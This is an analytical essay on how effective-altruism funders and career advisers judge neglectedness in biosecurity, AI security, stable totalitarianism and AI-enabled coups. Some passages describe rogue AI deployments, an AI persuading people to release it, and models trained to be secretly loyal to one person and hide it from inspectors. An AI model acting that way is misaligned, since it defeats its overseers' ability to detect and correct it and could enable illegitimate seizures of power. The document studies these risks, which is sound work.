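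People who worry about AI reply that the obstacles are real but shrinking. NTI concedes that turning an AI design into an engineered virus is not trivial, but it points to AI agents that can plan experiments and interpret data, and that are starting to work with laboratory equipment and advanced robotics. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, a machine that does the manual work would remove that obstacle. Nobody has tested this in a trial with numbers comparable to those from 2025, so the reply is a forecast, though progress in AI since then makes it a reasonable one.

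The two sides disagree more about which threats matter most than about how to respond. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals begins with masks, air filters and disinfectants, which would help against a natural virus, a laboratory leak or a weapon designed with AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would also be useful even without AI. Only the testing of AI models and the safeguards built into them depend on the argument that AI adds to the risk. If Batalis is right that AI gets too much of the attention, those are the measures to cut first.

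## Information security and AI-enabled cyberattacks

Information security, the protection of computer systems and data against unauthorised access or change, is a much larger field than biosecurity. The market research firm Gartner (2025) put worldwide customer spending on it at $193 billion in 2024 and expected $213 billion in 2025. Gartner's forecast for 2026 is now $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast*. That is nearly twice the $130 billion estimate for world spending on disease outbreaks. The forecast covers the software, services and network equipment that companies, governments and consumers buy. Its categories exclude the salaries of organisations' own security staff, so the total is probably higher.

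People worried about AI have two separate aims in this field. They want to protect powerful AI models from theft and tampering, and to protect everyone else from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The complaint that neglectedness is used inconsistently refers to the cyberattacks. But funders and career advisers who wrote about crowding mostly discussed protecting AI systems, and in the most detailed count, defence against AI-enabled attacks was rated the better resourced of the two.

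### The shortage of specialists in 2019

In June 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, argued in a personal capacity that more people concerned about those risks should train in information security. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) expected states and other capable attackers to target the leading AI projects as the technology grew more valuable. A thief might be malicious or careless, and might be the first to use a very powerful system. Theft could also speed up a race between developers, leaving less time for alignment research and safety checks.

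Zabel and Muehlhauser made a related argument about biosecurity. Someone studying how quickly the world could develop drugs against different pathogens might note weaknesses in current defences in order to fix them, but a spy who read the notes would learn where to attack. The two had the impression that many national security specialists believed some states were running bioweapons programmes, and they thought states were also the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Concern about such spying was already making it harder for Open Philanthropy and its grantees to study parts of the problem.

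Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that the security profession, despite having hundreds of billions of dollars behind it, had not supplied the people needed to work on catastrophic risks. Their evidence was their own attempt to hire one. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time expert to assess which protective measures were feasible, help grantees adopt them, and build up a group of specialists concerned with catastrophic risk. Sixteen months later it had hired nobody. Senior security professionals told them it was a seller's market. The best candidates could choose jobs running large teams on interesting projects, with pay in six or seven figures, and an unusual post at a foundation offered less prestige.

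The failed search is good evidence that money alone wasn't enough to get this kind of help. It is weaker evidence of a general shortage, because several of the difficulties were specific to Open Philanthropy. Its staff knew too little about the field to judge candidates well. They were also cautious about giving a new employee access to sensitive information, and they feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with whoever got the job. A bank filling an ordinary vacancy would have had fewer of these problems, and an AI company might have too.

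Zabel and Muehlhauser also estimated that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk, mostly to do with AI. They considered it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. These are estimates of the jobs employers would want to fill, but neglectedness depends on how many people already do the work, and they gave no figure for that.

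Zabel and Muehlhauser treated the size of the security profession mainly as a source of competition that raised the salaries of the people they needed, rather than as a reason against the work. They also suggested training at a company such as Google, or at an intelligence agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ, before moving to an organisation working on catastrophic risks. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

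Their case depends on how much a specialist's motives affect the work. An engineer who keeps foreign spies out of an AI company protects its models equally well whether or not that engineer has thought about human extinction. Zabel and Muehlhauser acknowledged this by saying that a new recruit adds value only if they are better than the person who would otherwise get the job, or understand AI's special problems better. They expected people concerned about catastrophes to pay more attention to attacks by states, which many ordinary employers have less reason to plan for.

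The difference is probably larger in research. Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned cryptographic methods that could let rival AI projects or states check how the others were using their computing power without seeing everything they did. Banks don't need such a tool, so their security spending would be little evidence of how crowded that research was, even though bank security and this research belong to the same profession.

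### The career decision of 80,000 Hours

Zabel and Muehlhauser had discussed their reasoning with staff at 80,000 Hours, who were considering researching careers in information security. The organisation published a career review of the field in January 2023 and added it to its priority career paths that April. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* again bases the case on the risk of theft. Hackers could steal instructions for making a dangerous virus or the details of a powerful AI model, so even careful developers' inventions might end up with reckless people.

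The announcement describes information security as "a relatively niche field". The industry had sales of $193 billion the following year, so the phrase makes more sense as a remark about the announcement's readers, who seldom see the career on lists of jobs for people who want to do good. Neglectedness comes up in connection with the problems that security skills could help solve, chiefly AI and pandemics. 80,000 Hours chose the career because it served those problems, which did not require calling cybersecurity as a whole neglected.

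The evidence for a shortage was mixed. 80,000 Hours cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031. That figure covers the whole profession, so although it shows that graduates will find jobs, it supports working for an insurance company as much as for any other employer. It also implies that many more people will enter the field, which on the usual heuristic makes a newcomer less valuable.

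80,000 Hours got more relevant evidence from people at important organisations, particularly AI companies, who often said that security roles were very important and hard to fill. Employers have an incentive to say this to an organisation that sends them applicants, but their account agrees with Open Philanthropy's experience and comes from the organisations that hold the models. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that someone who trained in security and failed to find a job at such an organisation would still have valuable skills, so following the advice would leave them less badly off if the shortage turns out to be smaller than expected.

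### Chaver's survey

Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, published the first detailed head count between November 2025, when Open Philanthropy took that name, and mid-February 2026. She called it a relatively shallow investigation and said it was not her employer's official position.

Chaver divided the work into three groups: securing AI and computing power against human attackers, securing systems against AI that acts without permission, and responding to AI's hacking abilities. She listed the main problems in each group and the organisations working on them, and estimated how many people at each organisation contributed. She used this information to shortlist neglected problems in what she called AI infrastructure security.

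| Problem | Estimated contributors | Chaver's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of model weights and algorithms | 30–40 | Shortlist |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 | Shortlist |
| Controlling who can use powerful models and chips | 2–10 | Shortlist |
| Verifying what large data centres are computing | 20–30 | Shortlist |
| Getting useful work safely from untrusted AI | 5–15 | Shortlist |
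| Preventing and responding to rogue deployments | 1–5 | Shortlist |
| Evaluating models' hacking abilities | 70–80 | Not a top priority |
| Red-teaming AI models | about 200 | Not a top priority |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | Not a top priority |
| Tracking AI attacks in the real world | 5–10 | Not on the shortlist |
| Securing code written by AI | 120–150 | Not on the shortlist |
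| Watermarks and proof of where digital content came from | 150–200 | Not on the shortlist |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A rogue deployment is an AI system running without its developer's oversight. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does.

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on the shortlisted problems with existential risk in mind. Many did it part time, so she put the total at 40 to 60 full-time equivalents. She warned that she had probably missed independent and unpublished research. Secret work inside companies and governments could be a large omission in this field, because organisations don't usually disclose how they protect their most valuable property.

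By a rough comparison, the field has grown at least as fast as Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast in 2019. Chaver's count of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents is already above the 25 roles they thought more likely than not by 2029, though below the 75 they thought plausible. The comparison is rough because they were estimating demand for security experts, while Chaver counted everyone who contributed, including policy researchers.

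At the 80,000 Hours rate of $100,000 per worker, 40 to 60 full-time equivalents count as $4 million to $6 million a year. The broad count for 2026 is about 50,000 times as large, which is a gap of more than nine points on the organisation's neglectedness scale. But the standard rate is too low for this profession. At $500,000 each, within the pay range Zabel and Muehlhauser described, the same people would cost $20 million to $30 million a year, and the gap would shrink by more than a point.

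Chaver, a grantmaker at the largest funder in AI safety, considered red-teaming, evaluations of hacking ability and the security of critical infrastructure to be important. But she did not recommend them as top priorities because she thought they were relatively well supplied with funding, talent and awareness. She therefore used crowding to set aside part of a technical field, including much of the work on AI-enabled cyberattacks. This counts against the idea that people in AI safety mention crowding only when the subject is politics.

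Chaver also compared one narrow count with another. For critical infrastructure, she counted the 150 to 200 people working on the problem in connection with AI, at organisations such as the US defence research agency DARPA. She did not dismiss the problem on the grounds that governments and utilities spend billions on protecting infrastructure. Someone using her method on AI-enabled power concentration would count the people studying what AI adds to the danger, and would leave out most political scientists.

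Chaver's counts support the shortlist less firmly than they seem to. She called the evaluation of models' hacking abilities relatively well resourced, with 70 to 80 people, but about 120 people worked on the shortlisted problems. The shortlist looks more neglected only when she divides it into smaller problems, some with fewer than ten people, and compares each with evaluations as a whole. She also wrote that the shortlisted problems have so much in common that people can move easily between them, which is a reason to treat them as a single field.

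Even the separate counts are close by the standards of the ITN framework. About twice as many people evaluated hacking abilities as worked on protecting model weights, a difference of less than one point on the 80,000 Hours scale. About 200 people worked on red-teaming and roughly three on rogue deployments, but even that gap is only about three and a half points, short of the four needed for a confident ranking. Chaver was giving career advice and did not claim that kind of confidence, but the counts alone are weak support for treating her conclusion as a finding about neglectedness.

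Only 5 to 10 people were tracking AI attacks in the real world, yet this work was not on the shortlist. Head count therefore can't have been the only factor in choosing the shortlist.

Chaver's expectations about what other people will do give her advice a firmer basis. She thought the US government and a fund set up by OpenAI would probably put more money into defence against AI hacking, but that people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to work on protecting systems from rogue AI, since many policymakers did not yet take the idea seriously. If she was right, some of the work done by an extra specialist in evaluations would have been done anyway, while an extra specialist in rogue deployments would do work that nobody else would. This argument holds whether the two areas now have 75 and three people respectively or the same number each. Whether an established field will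 take up the AI version of its problem also matters for the comparison with political science.

She gave two examples of what a few people can achieve. RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on securing model weights that became a voluntary industry standard, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it in their safety policies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted a way of verifying the location of AI chips, which the Trump administration mentioned in its AI Action Plan and the chipmaker Nvidia later developed as a feature. She was recruiting for the field and chose successes, so these examples are weak evidence about the average project, but they do show that the work is tractable enough for policy researchers to get the attention of very large companies.

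Chaver also listed arguments against working in security, which she described as reasonable. A superintelligent AI might get past any human protection, in which case only alignment would help. The costs could be too high, or an AI might simply persuade someone to let it out. Other parts of AI safety might be smaller and at least as important. She answered mainly that security problems are well defined and engineers already have many techniques for them, so people can make measurable progress even if nobody solves alignment in time.

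### How AI-enabled attacks came to be studied

Researchers began studying AI-enabled attacks before anyone had counted how many people were doing so. Zabel and Muehlhauser noted in 2019 that some researchers saw automated hacking and defence as one of the most likely ways for AI to transform the world before it reached human-level generality. The two wanted people with security expertise to investigate.

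For several years, few people in effective altruism seem to have taken much interest in AI-enabled cyberattacks. EA Forum's *Information security*, a dated list of posts, includes two short reports on AI and malware by Madhav Malhotra from March 2023 and his research agenda on existential cybersecurity risks from that September. None received more than eight points from readers. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post has 187, and a 2024 post by Jeffrey Ladish about AI companies' failure to secure their model weights has 73. Forum votes are a crude measure, but these fit the written arguments, in which protecting AI came first.

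As AI models improved, AI-enabled cyberattacks went from a possibility to something people could measure. Participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and in an Anthropic fellowship tested how well AI agents could attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. According to their description, quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, they assembled 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, since the models could not have read about those attacks beforehand.

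The stated purpose was to find out the economic effect of these abilities. As with tests of models' knowledge of virology, the size of the established industry is little reason to avoid such work. An AI company also has to know what its own model can do before releasing it because it is responsible for the product, and that responsibility hardly depends on how neglected security is.

Real attacks then drew attention from people well outside AI safety. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it was highly confident a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to hack governments, chemical companies and others. An EA Forum reader asked why the news wasn't getting more attention. Security specialists did notice the subject, and the December issue of Schneier's newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2025) had an item on AI as a cyberattacker.

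In 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, which let them bypass two-factor authentication. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, called it the first documented case of its kind. In the same week Microsoft announced that a system combining several AI models had found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking software, including four critical ones that could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

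These two reports show how differently this field has developed from work on most other catastrophic risks. Google and Microsoft defend products that billions of people use and lose customers if they fail, so they had a commercial reason to act as soon as the threat became real. They also had the models and staff to do so. People worried about catastrophes had been discussing automated hacking for years, but no philanthropist had to persuade the companies to act.

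80,000 Hours has since covered the subject too. In May 2026 it described a report by the evaluation group METR on whether AI systems could already start rogue deployments inside AI companies, and in September it published an account of what it called the first AI-coordinated cyberattack on a real company. Rogue deployments had the fewest contributors of any problem in Chaver's survey, between one and five. That figure is probably too low now, but nobody has published a new count.

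### Money for defence in 2026

The effect of AI-enabled attacks is surprisingly hard to see in total security spending. In July 2025 Gartner expected the world to spend $240 billion in 2026. *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales et al., 2025) raised that figure to $244 billion in September, and a year later it was $247.5 billion. This 3 per cent increase over 14 months is small given the capabilities AI models gained in that time, and changes in exchange rates also affected the figures. The market was already growing by more than 10 per cent a year for other reasons.

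Spending aimed at AI is growing much faster. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner puts the market for securing AI systems and agents at $3 billion in 2026 and expects it to reach $16 billion by 2030. Gartner separately forecasts that the market for ordinary security products with AI built in will grow from $49 billion to $204 billion over the same period. Those products use AI for defence, but much of the money would have gone to older versions anyway, so the increase overstates the new effort.

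It is uncertain how much the $3 billion helps with the problems on Chaver's shortlist. Customers are mostly paying to protect the AI tools they use in their own businesses. Chaver observed that the security the market currently demands can fall far short of the highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. But if just 1 per cent of the money helped with the shortlisted problems, that would be $30 million a year, at least as much as the 40 to 60 full-time workers would cost at $500,000 each. A small error in judging which spending is relevant could therefore double the estimate of existing resources.

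Some specialists in the established field think it is poorly prepared for AI. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that the arrangements for finding, disclosing and fixing flaws in the cloud systems AI runs on are inadequate, and noted that the institutions responsible were not designed to cover those systems. This supports discounting the broad count heavily, at least for the security of AI itself.

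Philanthropic funding has grown too, though it remains small by comparison. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024, and has since been giving substantially more. The $168 million therefore covers much besides security. AI companies have also paid for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the fund's remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

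According to Software Strategies Blog, firewall equipment was the only category whose growth forecast Gartner raised in September 2026, and the reason was the move to post-quantum cryptography rather than AI. Governments and companies are adopting this encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Under NSA guidance, networking equipment such as routers should use only the new algorithms by 2030. Many existing firewalls can't run these algorithms, so their owners will have to replace them early.

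Gartner now expects firewall sales to grow by 13.4 per cent in 2027 instead of 7.8 per cent, which adds $1.08 billion that year. It expects at least a fifth of customers in government, finance and defence to upgrade in 2027, and more than 30 per cent in 2028.

A donor would find it hard to add much to that effort, because the budgets are enormous, governments are setting deadlines, and equipment vendors profit from every replacement. The usual reasoning about crowded fields seems to work well here, and it supports Chaver's advice to leave mainstream cyber defence to others.

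Stronger security may also increase the concentration of power, which Chaver included among the arguments against her own recommendations. Measures that keep thieves away from a powerful model also keep it in the hands of the few people who control it. Leaving a model easy to steal is dangerous too, since the thief could be a dictatorship. Deciding how tightly to guard an AI system therefore requires a view about who might misuse it, including its owners.

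## Stable totalitarianism, 2022 to 2024

80,000 Hours wrote about dictators with powerful AI for several years before AI-enabled coups became a separate topic. It focused then on stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. Totalitarian governments demand complete subservience from the whole population and enforce it with surveillance, mass violence and an official ideology. So far none has lasted a century. Many academics and think tanks study how to keep countries democratic, so stable totalitarianism is a good place to check whether 80,000 Hours rated political problems as less neglected because of the size of established fields.

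In June 2020, 80,000 Hours used its own research and suggestions from six advisers to list issues that might be as pressing as its top priorities but that it had not investigated enough to know. The list included both stable totalitarianism and safeguarding liberal democracy. 80,000 Hours noted that political scientists, historians, politicians and others already put a great deal of effort into protecting liberal democracy. It made no such remark about stable totalitarianism, and asked for more research.

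### Benjamin Hilton's profile

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours published *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a short, exploratory profile by Benjamin Hilton. Hilton (2022) knew of nobody working full time on the problem and concluded that it was highly neglected. He didn't mention political science or the organisations that defend democracy, though he may have considered them and judged them irrelevant. This narrow count made the political problem look as neglected as possible, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right.

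Most of Hilton's argument came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a chapter on the totalitarian threat for a 2008 book about global catastrophes. Caplan thought past totalitarian regimes had ended because foreign armies defeated them, or because a dictator died and news of better lives in freer countries encouraged the successors to relax control. A world government would leave no freer countries to compare with, and technology could help rulers live longer or watch their subjects. Hilton added that better lie detectors could help a regime keep out anyone who didn't truly believe in its ideology, and he worried that AI would make such regimes harder to dislodge.

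Hilton thought that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual, and so that the risk was much lower than Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts a thousand years or more. A regime that ruled the world for 2,000 years and then collapsed would count for Caplan but not for Hilton, so they disagreed partly because they were estimating different things.

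### Stephen Clare's count

80,000 Hours published a much longer profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, in June 2024 and last updated it that October. In it, Clare (2024) again called the problem highly neglected and knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on it, but also counted indirect work, which Hilton had left out.

Clare first added the think tanks and research institutes that protect democratic institutions. He estimated their combined budgets for this kind of work at $10 million to $100 million a year, but called the estimate uncertain and didn't show how he reached it. His examples included Freedom House, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and research centres at Stanford and Notre Dame. He said he had not looked deeply at what these organisations do.

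He then argued that a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country, so most countries have a strong incentive to prevent one. He suggested that the total might therefore include a large fraction of NATO countries' military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, and part of what democracies spend on diplomacy and foreign aid.

NATO's spending is at least 12,000 times the think tanks' budgets. If one dollar in 10,000 of it went to useful work against stable totalitarianism, that would be $120 million a year, more than the top of Clare's range for the think tanks. Clare granted the general point, writing that extra effort starts to look much less valuable if even a small fraction of the money pays for effective work.

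He answered that the worst outcomes would come about in particular ways. A technological breakthrough might make large-scale conquest possible again and then let the conqueror rule indefinitely. He thought almost none of the institutions he had counted were paying attention to this possibility.

This is the right kind of answer because it is about the aims of the established field, but Clare gave little evidence for it. He had not studied the think tanks closely, and one of his own notes is evidence against his claim about the military. In it he quotes Mark Esper, who as US defense secretary reportedly said that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years. The Pentagon was evidently thinking about the breakthrough, though perhaps not about a dictator using it to rule forever. Clare also attributed the fall of Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial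 Japan and the Khmer Rouge to military defeat, so it is odd to treat armies as almost irrelevant.

The count also lacks an estimate of how much existing work at AI governance organisations already bore on the problem. Clare thought that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism depend on advanced AI, and his first suggestion for readers was to work on AI governance at organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI or RAND. An estimate of these organisations' relevant work would have been more informative than the NATO budget. It would also have replaced a count of zero, which the formula for marginal value can't use because doubling zero still gives zero.

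### The probability estimate

Clare wrote that the only reason stable totalitarianism might not be among the world's most important problems was that it seemed less likely than some other catastrophes. To estimate its likelihood over roughly the next century, Clare multiplied three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

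0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

That is 0.31 per cent, or 1 in 320. Clare gave 0.3 per cent and "about 1 in 330", a trivial difference that apparently arose because he rounded the percentage before converting it.

An earlier version of the profile gave a far lower figure, using different steps as well as different numbers. David Althaus, who co-wrote an essay on the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, was quoting that version when he gave Clare's estimate as 1 in 30,000.

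| Step | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI gives whoever controls it a decisive edge: 10% | Permanent rule becomes technically possible: 25% |
| Who uses it | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to entrench their rule: 25% |
| Success | The state entrenches its rule perpetually: 1% | They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and entrench their rule: 5% |
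| Overall | 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 | 0.31%, or 1 in 320 |

The new figures were in place by October 2024, when 80,000 Hours reposted the profile on the EA Forum. In an introductory note, it mentioned that it had updated the article after feedback, but not that its estimate was now about a hundred times higher. The figure for the middle step changed most, rising more than eightfold. In the earlier version, this step required a totalitarian state to win the race to build the AI, or the winner to become totalitarian. The revised step requires only someone who tries to seize lasting power, and that person could start out as the elected leader of a democracy or the head of a company. Another reader who found 1 in 30,000 far too low had asked about both of these possibilities.

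The two versions are easy to confuse because 0.3 per cent appears in both. In the earlier version it was the chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power, however briefly it lasted, whereas in the revised version it is the chance of a regime that entrenches itself.

A hundredfold change in importance is worth four points on the 80,000 Hours scale, yet the revised profile had the same rating, "sometimes recommended", as Hilton's in 2022. The calculation therefore seems to have been used more to illustrate the judgment than to reach it. A risk of 0.3 per cent is also well within the range of published estimates for an existential biological catastrophe, so that figure alone doesn't explain why stable totalitarianism ranks much lower.

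Clare explained that he thought the chance of success was low partly because he expected the rest of the world to resist, yet he had largely set aside other countries' armies when he judged neglectedness. The two positions are compatible if governments aren't preparing for permanent dictatorship now but would fight one when they saw it coming. The case for a low probability then depends on governments noticing in time. Clare suggested that making sure this resistance happens could itself be a reason to work on the problem.

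### Objections from Althaus

Althaus doubted that most countries would resist. He pointed out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and he saw a loose alliance today among Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. If he is right, Clare's estimate is too low. Clare's widest count would also be misleading, because some of the world's large armies might help a totalitarian power or not oppose it.

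Another reader replied that these governments share no ideology and that their alliance would probably break up once they no longer had the United States to oppose, much as the victors of the Second World War split into NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Althaus agreed that the alliance was loose but thought a shared hatred of Western secular democracy could hold it together as long as Western democracies had influence abroad. Neither offered evidence that would settle how such governments would behave if one gained a decisive lead in AI.

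Althaus also objected that a regime could cause immense suffering indefinitely without controlling most of humanity's future. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or even most of it, but he thought the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part and cause such suffering might exceed 1 per cent. He roughly guessed that autocracies produce 20 to 25 per cent of world output. If they neither reform nor fall, a simple extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future.

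The extrapolation is crude, since few governments have lasted for centuries without changing, but the objection does reveal a weakness in Clare's calculation. Clare thought totalitarianism might be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over one great power and entrenching itself there. Such a regime would not have to dominate the world, yet the last step in his calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals. If "rivals" means other states, the 0.3 per cent leaves out much of the route he thought might be most likely. 80,000 Hours later widened its concern to small groups whose control falls short of totalitarianism, and in June 2025 it replaced its entry on stable totalitarianism with one on AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of its list (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 2025).

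### Caplan's 5 per cent

Clare summarised his profile for newsletter readers in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (August 2024). He put the chance of stable totalitarianism at much less than 1 per cent and noted that others had estimated as much as 5 per cent, but didn't mention that the higher estimate covered a much longer period. Caplan repeated that estimate in a post for Econlib (2008), giving a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

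If the danger is the same in every century, 5 per cent over a thousand years works out at about 0.5 per cent a century:

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.0051

If the risk is constant over time, Caplan's estimate for this century is only about 1.6 times Clare's revised one, but roughly 170 times the earlier 0.003 per cent. Anyone who expects the danger to peak when AI first becomes powerful enough would put far more of Caplan's 5 per cent into this century.

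The outcomes differ as well. Caplan estimated the chance of a totalitarian world government lasting a thousand years, while Clare estimated the chance of totalitarian rule lasting indefinitely, with or without a world government. Their reasons differ even more. In a passage that Clare quotes in a note, Caplan lowered his estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the next thousand years, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. Caplan thought most of the danger came from political unification, whereas Clare was mainly worried about AI, so the similarity of their numbers is weak evidence that either is right.

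Caplan was not alarmed by his own figure. He told Econlib readers that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He was more concerned that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes would persuade countries to unite under a government that could turn totalitarian. Hilton and Clare both took this risk seriously, but thought some increase in global cooperation might be needed against pandemics and other dangers.

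### Solvability and the ranking

Caplan's worry also makes it harder to know what would help. Clare suggested that countries might eventually set up shared institutions to monitor advanced AI development, with technology to shut down dangerous systems remotely. He acknowledged that a would-be dictator might capture these institutions. Some defensive technologies could also help a totalitarian government. Better cybersecurity, for example, can protect dissidents from such a government but also protect its AI projects from other countries.

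Clare had broader doubts about solvability. War, resistance movements and the deaths of dictators have ended past totalitarian regimes, and most of his readers couldn't influence any of these. He thought trying would be seriously risky even if they could. He suggested more modest ways to help: AI governance, research into the risks of global coordination, defensive technologies and support for democratic institutions.

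Althaus considered this too pessimistic. He said people could work in foreign policy, investigate corruption in autocracies as journalists, or make money laundering harder for those regimes. He thought it no harder to have an impact there than on risks from AI, and possibly much easier for people with the right background. Although he was arguing for greater concern about totalitarianism, he was also the one who raised crowding as a point against it, saying the area was arguably more crowded than AI.

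Clare's low probability would not by itself put a highly neglected problem far down a list ranked by the ITN formula. A problem that is a tenth as important but receives a hundredth of the resources scores ten times higher if it is equally tractable. So either doubts about solvability must have mattered a great deal, or 80,000 Hours was not applying the formula strictly. The profile gives some support to both explanations. In it, 80,000 Hours gave no numerical score for solvability and wrote that it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities here than in its top priority areas. In the October repost, 80,000 Hours classed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", a problem that might be extremely pressing but whose nature is unclear and whose solutions are not well developed.

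These published reasons do not include a crowded field, so they do not support the charge that 80,000 Hours set stable totalitarianism aside because political scientists were already working on it enough. Clare considered the established effort to defend democracy, along with the armies of NATO, and still judged the problem highly neglected. Anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours ranked it too low has good grounds to question the probability estimate or the pessimism about solutions.

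A related 80,000 Hours profile, *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, gives the charge more support. It repeats the 2020 observation that political scientists and others put a great deal of effort into the area, adds that 80,000 Hours is not sure how to improve on that effort, and groups the area with economic growth as "less neglected". But 80,000 Hours still gave the problem the same rating as stable totalitarianism, and named voting reform and election security as relatively neglected ways to help. When a forum user, Elskivi, asked why there was so little material on problems such as these two, Arden from 80,000 Hours answered that, from a longtermist perspective (one that gives great weight to the distant future), such problems were mostly even more neglected than AI safety.

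## AI-enabled coups and extreme power concentration since 2025

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report for Forethought, an Oxford research group, on how AI could let one person or a few people seize a state. Two months later, 80,000 Hours replaced stable totalitarianism with AI-enabled power grabs on its list of problems. It based its first profile of the new problem largely on the report, and Hadshar later wrote the profile that replaced it.

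### Why seizing power has taken many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could remove this need. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and the paper describes people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power.

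Very few people need to take an active part in a coup. In a note to the current profile, 80,000 Hours mentions the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson explained how this is possible in episode *46* of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they try to end up with whoever is going to win. The plotters mainly need to convince everyone in the army that everyone else has already accepted the new regime. They take a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody resists, the announcement looks true. A tenth of an army can win this way even when most of the rest prefer the old government, because soldiers can't safely ask one another what they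 think.

A small force can seize and keep power only if far more people go along with it. Davidson cited a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. In established democracies, plotters rarely take power in the first place, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

An elected leader can also remove the checks on their own power, which scholars call an executive coup or self-coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. This route is slower and requires loyal judges, legislators and officials. The leader also has to give them justifications they can accept, which limits how openly the leader can grab power.

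If robots could do soldiers' jobs and AI systems could do civil servants' jobs, a leader would no longer have to persuade people to do them. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because the regime could replace the strikers. It could also replace its own supporters, including those who helped it take power.

### Loyalty to one person

Machines could still refuse illegal orders if their makers trained them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect considerable pressure for this, especially in the armed forces, but they doubt that it will always succeed. A head of state is often the formal commander of the military, which is a respectable reason to ask that its robots obey him. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots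 then obey an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that programming such robots to follow the president's instructions might be entirely legal under current American law.

The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successor. Years later the company supplies the military with a system that tries to hide this loyalty from inspectors. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, which gives the idea some experimental support, but in April 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. Forethought accepted that detection methods would improve too, but worried that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing,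 or too little access to its models and training data.

If only a few people had the most capable AI, they might not need loyal machines inside the state. They could use it to develop weapons, break into existing military systems, or plan a political campaign against opponents with much worse advice. This advantage would also make the other routes easier, for instance by helping a company executive hide a secret loyalty.

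Davidson pointed out that a plotter would not have to control every military AI system. If 10 per cent obeyed the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the coup could succeed. This applies Singh's account of human armies to AI, and it means that training military AI to stay out of politics would not be enough to prevent a coup.

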